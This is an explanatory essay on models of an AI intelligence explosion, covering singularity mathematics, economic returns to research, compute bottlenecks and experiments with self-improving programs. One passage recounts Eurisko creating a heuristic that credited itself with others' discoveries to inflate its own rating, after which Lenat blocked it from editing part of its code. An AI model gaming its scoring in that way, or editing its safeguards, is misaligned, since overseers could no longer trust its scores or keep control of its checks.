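The function f(A) = A² produces a singularity in the smooth version. In the step-by-step version, A starts at 1 and goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but every value is finite. If each round takes a year, A stays finite at every date for any choice of f, because only finitely many rounds can have finished and each adds a finite amount.

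A singularity therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Write Tₙ for the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds. His theorem is that capability has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

To prove this, we consider three cases. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up without limit, infinitely many rounds finish before some date, and capability passes every finite level before then. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed it, however many rounds there are.

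Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If generation n takes 1/n years, the generations become arbitrarily short, but their total length, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit. If generation n takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years, the total is finite, at about 101 years.

Ord uses two extreme loops to show how sharp this boundary is. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. In the other, round n takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at a level of 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second has gained only about 70 after half a century. The example is also a good reason not to measure danger by whether a loop has a singularity.

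Generation time is different from doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double. If every round takes a year but each gain is proportionally much larger than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. An AI's capability can therefore double faster and faster without ever reaching a singularity.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades. Improving the main training process takes months, and a system can rewrite its harness in seconds. But if the network stays the same, the system will probably soon run out of useful changes to the harness, so harness rewrites alone can't take self-improvement very far.

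The four-year example changes a great deal if no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so the process reaches this floor after 45 months, at 16 times its starting level. It then doubles every three months. The table also includes a process with a one-year floor, which might exist if people insisted on a long review of each new system, and a process that never speeds up.

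| Time from start | No floor | Three-month floor | One-year floor | Every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 years | | 512 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 years | | 537 million | 512 | 32 |

At the four-year mark, where the original model has its singularity, the three-month version has reached 32. The two grow identically until three months before that, so nobody could have distinguished them by their growth alone up to then. Six years after the four-year mark, the three-month version has passed 500 million. By then, the version with a year-long review is 16 times ahead of the process that never speeds up. A human-machine team can therefore transform its field without a singularity. A company that removes its people will still have a minimum doubling time, set by its training runs.

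Ord's theorem implies that any time floor, even one second, rules out an intelligence explosion in the infinite sense that Cunningham and colleagues use. Proving that no such explosion can happen would offer little reassurance, because progress could still be very fast.

### What a rising curve can show

Some measures of ability can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks. At 99 per cent it fails about once in 100, and at 99.9 per cent about once in 1,000. If it reaches 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite. A graph of that number would seem to show a singularity, even though reliability had only risen to 100 per cent.

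Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in other coordinates, while the singularity at the centre remains. Vinge's comparison is therefore with a place where, as physicists now understand it, nothing becomes infinite.

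The best-known measure of general AI ability, the time horizon, has a similar problem. It is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do the same work. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. Another system might also do harder tasks with far less compute.

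Other changes of scale don't affect whether a quantity has a singularity. Taking the logarithm of a measure, as chess ratings do, can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential may therefore only be using different scales, but a disagreement about whether it has a singularity is usually real, unless one side has chosen a measure like time between failures.

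A rising growth rate is weaker evidence of a coming singularity than it may seem. Ord imagines an AI whose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the power-law equation, any steady rise in the growth rate means that r is above 1 and a singularity is coming. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability follows e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and stays finite. It grows about 1,300-fold in the first year and about 3 trillion-fold over two years.

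Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months count against the power law, in which the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by the same amount every month. The first two rates have reciprocals of 10 and 5, so the next would be 0, which means infinite growth by the third month, not 30 per cent. The power law would instead produce a series like 10, 11.1, 12.5 and 14.3 per cent, which rises much more slowly at first but becomes infinite after ten months.

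No amount of such data can show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on growth at every level of capability up to infinity. Growth can still slow down or speed up beyond the range measured so far. Ord nevertheless counts r above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. He wants AI companies to be required to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. A floor on generation time rules out a singularity, and those figures would show how close each company was to its floor.

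### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects any explosion to go through phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more and more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
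3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the example with a three-month floor, phase 1 lasts 45 months and phase 2 begins with the first quarterly doubling. Human-machine teams belong to phase 1, the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. On this account, the most striking acceleration happens while machines are replacing people, and it stops once fully automated research reaches its top speed.

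The ceiling in phase 3 could be well below the best that any intelligence could achieve. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack the information that some skills require, or the first system in the series may have flaws that stop it improving. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels.

The phases depend on Ord's stated assumption that each round improves capability by a fixed proportion. If gains shrink from round to round, as Thorstad expects, phase 2 would be slower than exponential and might hardly be noticeable. Ord also warns that a process can be dangerous without accelerating indefinitely. If AI made research ten times as fast and research then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

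### The population that was due to become infinite in November 2026

World population is one long data series that did follow a curve with a singularity. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of past world population, as Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Their formula implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months by late 2025, with an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

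The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population from becoming infinite. But the formula was serious, and according to Shendruk it matched the real population until the 1990s.

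The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed that for most of history the population grew to whatever size the available technology could feed. Together, these assumptions make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size, which is the power law with r = 2.

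Kremer tested this on population estimates that begin a million years ago, with about 125,000 people. The growth rate rose by roughly half a percentage point for each additional billion people. In his simplest regression, population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, though this fell to 62 per cent when he gave more weight to the longer periods. When he estimated the exponent r from the data, he got values between about 1.9 and 2.4. Among regions that had no contact with one another before 1500, technology progressed faster in the larger ones, which would have started with more people.

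The figures from before 200 BC are rough because they rest on archaeology and anthropology. Some of Kremer's tests also find a break around 1800, which would fit a history of separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution, about as well as one smooth curve. Even so, the growth rate clearly rose with the population over a very long time, which ordinary exponential growth can't explain.

The pattern stopped after population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. By the 1980s growth was down to 1.8 per cent, when Kremer's relationship implied well over 2. People had become richer and were having fewer children, so the additional inventions of a larger population no longer produced more people. Even without this change, the minimum time between generations would have stopped the curve, because the formula eventually implied a population doubling in six months, which is shorter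 than a pregnancy.

Kremer's loop shows that growth can follow a curve with a singularity while the population multiplies more than 20,000-fold, and then leave the curve because one link in the loop fails. The loop consisted entirely of people, so it can't show what machines will do. AI systems that do research could restore the broken link, since the proceeds of an invention can buy more of them without anyone having to raise a child. Other links in their loop could fail, including the supply of chips.

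### Checking the economy for signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, published in a journal in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to have this effect on the whole economy. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour, energy, materials and other inputs. If it can't replace them easily, faster computers eventually make no difference, because the other inputs limit production. If it can, the economy comes to consist largely of computers producing more computers, and its growth rate keeps rising.

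In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and substitutes fairly easily for labour. Growth looked ordinary for decades and went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rose, by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrank. Nordhaus called this a singularity, but in the simplified case he solved, output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's preferred curve, and is finite on every date. For practical purposes, he dated the singularity from when economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year.

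He then applied six tests to American data, most of it up to about 2014. Two gave weakly positive results:

- The share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, around 2100.
- Information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital, but was more than a century away from the same level.

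The other four were negative or unclear. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. Capital per unit of output was not rising, and Nordhaus found no sign that official statistics were missing a surge in productivity. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour were too close to the dividing line to show which side the economy was on. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

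His tests are better at showing that a singularity hasn't begun than at dating one. He got his dates by extending recent trends in a straight line, but in his own simulation the trends bend sharply upwards after decades of looking ordinary. His data also end before the AI systems that prompted the current debate.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated on 1 July 2026, covers those systems with 12 tests, three of them Nordhaus's. It drops his test of capital per unit of output because the ratio could move either way, since machines that produced ever more would eventually lower it. The lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. Output, productivity and total energy use were growing at about their usual rates, while interest rates and electricity generation had risen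 a little.

The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years. The lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so it counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The ratings therefore don't show that anything changed when capable AI arrived.

One of the new indicators helps assess whether machines could run the loop alone. For each dollar spent on a product, the lab estimates how much eventually pays for capital and how much for labour, including labour throughout the supply chain. If capital's share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making the product, and everything needed to make it, without human work. For electronics, the industry that a self-reproducing population of computers would need most, the share was flat or falling slightly. In mid-2026, the factories and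 supply chains that the loop relies on therefore needed about as much human labour per dollar as before. AI could still be speeding up research inside the companies that develop it, since a faster research loop would take time to show up in national statistics.

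## Economic models of research shared between people and machines

How fast AI improves inside a company depends on how much progress each additional researcher, human or AI, adds. Economists have studied this for human researchers in many industries, and some now apply the same models to research that people share with AI.

### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

Most of these models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord gives its central equation as

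dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is ½, a company has to quadruple its staff to double its pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage rate at which a fixed staff can improve it further.

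Growth therefore slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Jones explained steady growth with a feedback loop like Kremer's, in which better technology supports more people and so more researchers. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that returns to research were falling in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a pattern Thorstad stresses.

AI research has used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples, both discoveries that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between the size of a network and the amount of data it learns from.

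### What changes when AI supplies the labour

A company can't double its human staff by having a good idea, but it can double its artificial staff that way. If A is the efficiency of its AI systems, a fixed amount of compute C can run a workforce of L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Progress now speeds up if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this as a ratio, λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. When the ratio exceeds 1, the equation has singular growth, although a real loop could grow this way only if generation times fell rapidly towards zero.

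Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and all of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

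Estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and one of the 90 per cent intervals ran from 0.4 to 2.7.

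Chan and colleagues also explain why the true figure could be different. These studies measure how much less compute it takes to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Compute was growing fast in the same years, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have depended on bigger computers. If so, the returns would be lower with compute held fixed. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would make the returns higher. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth they now use it to predict.

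Returns below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

People can also stay in this loop. Suppose that human and artificial researchers do the same kind of work, so that their efforts add up, and AI supplies a share s of the total. A 1 per cent rise in AI efficiency then raises total effort by only s per cent, and progress speeds up if s times the returns to research (λ/β) is greater than 1. AI therefore has to supply just over half of the effort if returns are 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, and more than five-sixths if they are 1.2, the bottom. If returns are below 1, progress doesn't speed up even when AI does all the research.

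### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues replace Jones's fixed exponents with elasticities, which can change as AI improves. Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find further improvements, as in Jones's equation. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. They treat human labour as an external input and hold it constant.

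Acceleration sustains itself if

(a) + (b × c) > 1

where a is the elasticity of new improvements to existing algorithms, b is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithms, and c is the elasticity of new improvements to AI capability.

Suppose that a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 1. If algorithms get 1 per cent better, the direct loop raises the flow of new improvements by 0.3 per cent. The AI loop raises capability by 0.5 per cent, which raises the flow by another 0.5 per cent. The total increase in the flow, 0.8 per cent, is smaller than the 1 per cent gain in the algorithms, so their percentage growth rate falls. If c were 1.6, the flow would increase by 0.3 + 0.8, or 1.1 per cent, and the growth rate would rise.

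Elasticities multiply along a loop because each step passes a change on to the next, so one weak step can stop the loop. The two loops' effects add because both contribute to the same flow of improvements. If AI does all the research, a = 1 − β and b × c = λ, which gives Jones's condition again.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent observed

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues restate it as a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed 1: the returns to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better algorithms.

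They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In past models, 1 per cent more training compute went with about 0.065 more points on the index, and they assume that 1 per cent better algorithms have the same effect. This makes the third number 6.5, so each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

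Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about fourfold in a survey for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

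That conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for leading systems that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the main training run and others cover everything. The table varies this rate and keeps their other numbers.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
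|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the observed 9 per cent is already enough.

The 9 per cent is also uncertain. It is an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones, so the latest gains could be above the threshold even if the average is below it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues that the individual uplift of Anthropic's staff is plausibly above two, based on the amount of code they produce. An uplift of two would mean about 4 per cent per point. Labour is only one input to research, so doubling each engineer's output would less than double the total effort.

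Research inputs may have begun to grow faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster without a matching rise in progress, that would mean lower returns and a higher threshold. The companies could reduce these uncertainties by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI labour.

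### When some of the work still needs people

The calculation so far treats research effort as a single quantity, but a project usually includes some work that AI can't do. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 90 per cent of it ten times faster. The AI's part takes 9 days and the people's part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI needed no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never run more than 10 times faster.

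Reassigning people can relax this limit. Suppose a senior researcher used to do the last ten days' work alone, while nine colleagues did the work that AI has taken over. If all ten can share the remaining work equally, it takes one day, and the limit rises to 100. This works only if the task divides easily and the colleagues are good at it. Ten people can check ten results at once, but they can't decide what to build next ten times faster. Once everybody is working on the human part, the company can speed up further only by hiring more people or getting AI to do more of the work.

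Tadepalli's model allows for this reassignment. It measures the human part as a share of working hours and lets staff move freely to whatever AI can't do. Research effort then has a ceiling of

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of research that AI can do. The number σ describes how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. For example, a company that is short of people to judge ideas might have AI test each idea more thoroughly. If σ is 0, no such exchange is possible. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from earlier economic models of automation.

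| Share of research AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human-only effort | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

The ceilings in the last column are so high that the supply of AI labour usually matters more. If a company's AI does ten times as much work as its human staff, total effort can't exceed 11 times the human-only level, whatever the ceiling.

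In this model, acceleration therefore sustains itself only if AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough to keep enlarging the artificial workforce, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and takes over new kinds of work fast enough to keep raising the ceiling, which he calls capability. Efficiency can't make up for a lack of capability. Tadepalli points out that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

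Both conditions can hold while people still do part of the research. In this model, the human share shrinks but never reaches zero. The model is therefore one of the few formal arguments that a human-machine team could produce an intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each of the two conditions, efficiency and capability, and both returns have to exceed 1. His efficiency return is 1.07, based on growth of about 2.5-fold a year in what AI can do with a given amount of compute and about 2.4-fold in research staff. His capability return is 3.45, based on his estimate that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

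Tadepalli then varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of cases. Reducing the central estimate for efficiency by 6 per cent would be enough to prevent an explosion in the model.

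The capability estimate may be too high. It relies on 96 METR tasks on which skilled people were timed. Choosing a research direction is hard to time or score, and AI may take over such work more slowly than the trend suggests. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which many economists consider the most serious obstacle.

### Can better researchers make up for a lack of compute?

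Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research as a combination of labour and compute for experiments. If AI multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed, the effect on progress depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Researchers can run fewer experiments by designing them well and discarding bad ideas early, but they still need compute to test the good ones.

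The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute easily enough for Jones's condition to remain the same. If it is exactly 1, the returns are multiplied by labour's share of research costs, so a share of one-third reduces returns of 1.9 to about 0.6, well below the threshold. If it is below 1, compute limits total effort however many AI researchers there are, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

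One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can replace labour. The estimate was 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible.

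Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to get larger as the leading models do. They replaced compute with the number of near-full-scale experiments that a company could run, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

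Neither estimate is conclusive. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, but the −0.10 estimate is meant to show how companies respond when that number changes. The 2.58 estimate depends on how they calculate compute prices, and another method lowers it to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

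The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of useful experiments, all the inputs to research grow together, and Jones's condition applies again even if labour can't replace compute at all. Whitfill and Wu reply that the leading model also uses the better algorithms, so a full-scale experiment still takes as much of the company's hardware as before, and the number of such experiments doesn't rise.

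If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand experiments instead of one. This one-time gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments would loosen the limit repeatedly. Nobody yet knows how far this ability can improve.

A compute bottleneck could also prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large increase in the speed of progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a standard formula in which labour can't easily replace compute. With the parameter value he examines, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about 12 days.

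Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Since that would be expensive, a company could start by asking its research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

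### Software, chip design and chip factories

If software improvements run short of compute, AI might help supply more. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe separate loops for software, chip technology and chip production. They expect AI to automate the loops in that order, with each adding to the earlier ones.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with earlier loops included | Further gain before physical limits |
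|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a new system | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and print enough chips | About 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Robots build and run the factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% | 10⁵-fold, using only resources on Earth |

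The gains are measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. An explosion that needs only better software is called a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and his co-authors use "AI-technology explosion" for one that also needs better chips, and "full-stack explosion" for one that needs all three loops.

The chances are their own judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chances rise from row to row partly because each doubling of hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For chip production, the argument hardly depends on new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Even a small improvement in their design therefore makes growth accelerate, as long as raw materials don't become too scarce. So a full-stack explosion is more likely to accelerate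 eventually than a software one, but it would be less sudden.

People would probably remain in the chip loops for longer. Much chip-making knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, which leaves less data for AI to learn from. Testing a new manufacturing process takes physical experiments, and robotics has improved relatively slowly. More countries would also have influence, because chip-making relies on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Davidson and his co-authors think a software explosion would most likely begin in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms.

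AI can also increase the supply of compute even if people do all the work of designing and making chips. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a loop in which more capable AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. This loop already operates at individual AI companies, but investors fund much of the companies' spending based on expectations, so the link between capability and money is looser than in the model.

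### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving nearly as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The core loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while doctors, builders and managers noticed much slower change.

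Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms and whether that gain shrinks. Suppose the elasticities in the core loop add up to 1.2, so algorithms accelerate. If each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms also reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to algorithms by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9, and their growth slows. A shortage of data could have this effect, because AI can't generate years of experience in running a hospital the way it can generate endless practice at making code run faster.

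The narrow acceleration may be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already gets half of the possible performance out of them, perfect code can only double performance. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which progress is fast until AI runs out of things it is good at improving.

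They expect the fastest progress in work that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics, games and software. Within AI research, this would mean faster progress in making existing models cheaper to run than in inventing new network designs, which take large experiments to test. People would remain most important in the parts of research where discovering a mistake takes a lot of time or resources.

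The gap could also close suddenly. A narrow system searching for ways to improve a test score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use. AI could then learn broad abilities as it works, including some that its developers had no data to teach it.

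## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

For more than 40 years, researchers have been building programs that rewrite parts of themselves. In almost every case, people chose the goal, wrote the test that scored each change and prevented the program from changing some parts of the system. Most of the programs got better at their task. The arguments for runaway growth depend on programs also getting better at making improvements, but far fewer experiments have checked whether this happens.

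### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of an interesting idea. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so Eurisko could apply them to one another and produce new ones. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and a new fleet won the next year after the organisers had changed the rules. This was Eurisko's best-known success, and it was the work of a human-machine team, because Lenat weeded out bad ideas from the program's results. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

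One of the new heuristics Eurisko created quickly received almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Eurisko could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he blocked it from changing a small part of its own code. Most later systems protect their scoring code in the same way.

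Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a self-rewriting program that would avoid all false improvements by making a change only after proving that the new version will do better on average, by a given measure of success. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until language models could act as agents, and the versions built since then have dropped the proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, using the example of a coding agent that gets a new testing tool. Even a tool that seems clearly useful may confuse the agent on projects that work differently, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

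### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial and error. It starts from one simple coding agent, made of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, and so do agents with few working offspring.
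2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes were ordinary ones, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and trying a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

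The archive mattered because improvement wasn't steady. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, in rounds 4 and 56. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always build on its latest version, one bad change could spoil later rounds.

In another comparison, the original agent made all the edits, even after better agents had been produced. Scores rose at first but soon flattened. This suggests that the agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents, since changing an agent's code is itself a coding task. However, the agents could change only the harness, not the language model or the rules for running the archive and choosing parents.

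Some of the gains carried over to a different model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used in the run, the original agent solved 19 per cent of a larger SWE-bench sample and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent. A company could therefore keep much of the improvement from such a loop when it moves to its next model.

### Loops that improve something else

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that people give it but does not modify itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of candidate programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only the best correct programs go back into the population and that the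 selection also favours variety.

People do a lot of work before the loop starts, describing the problem and writing a first program, usually a naive one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing what it produced.

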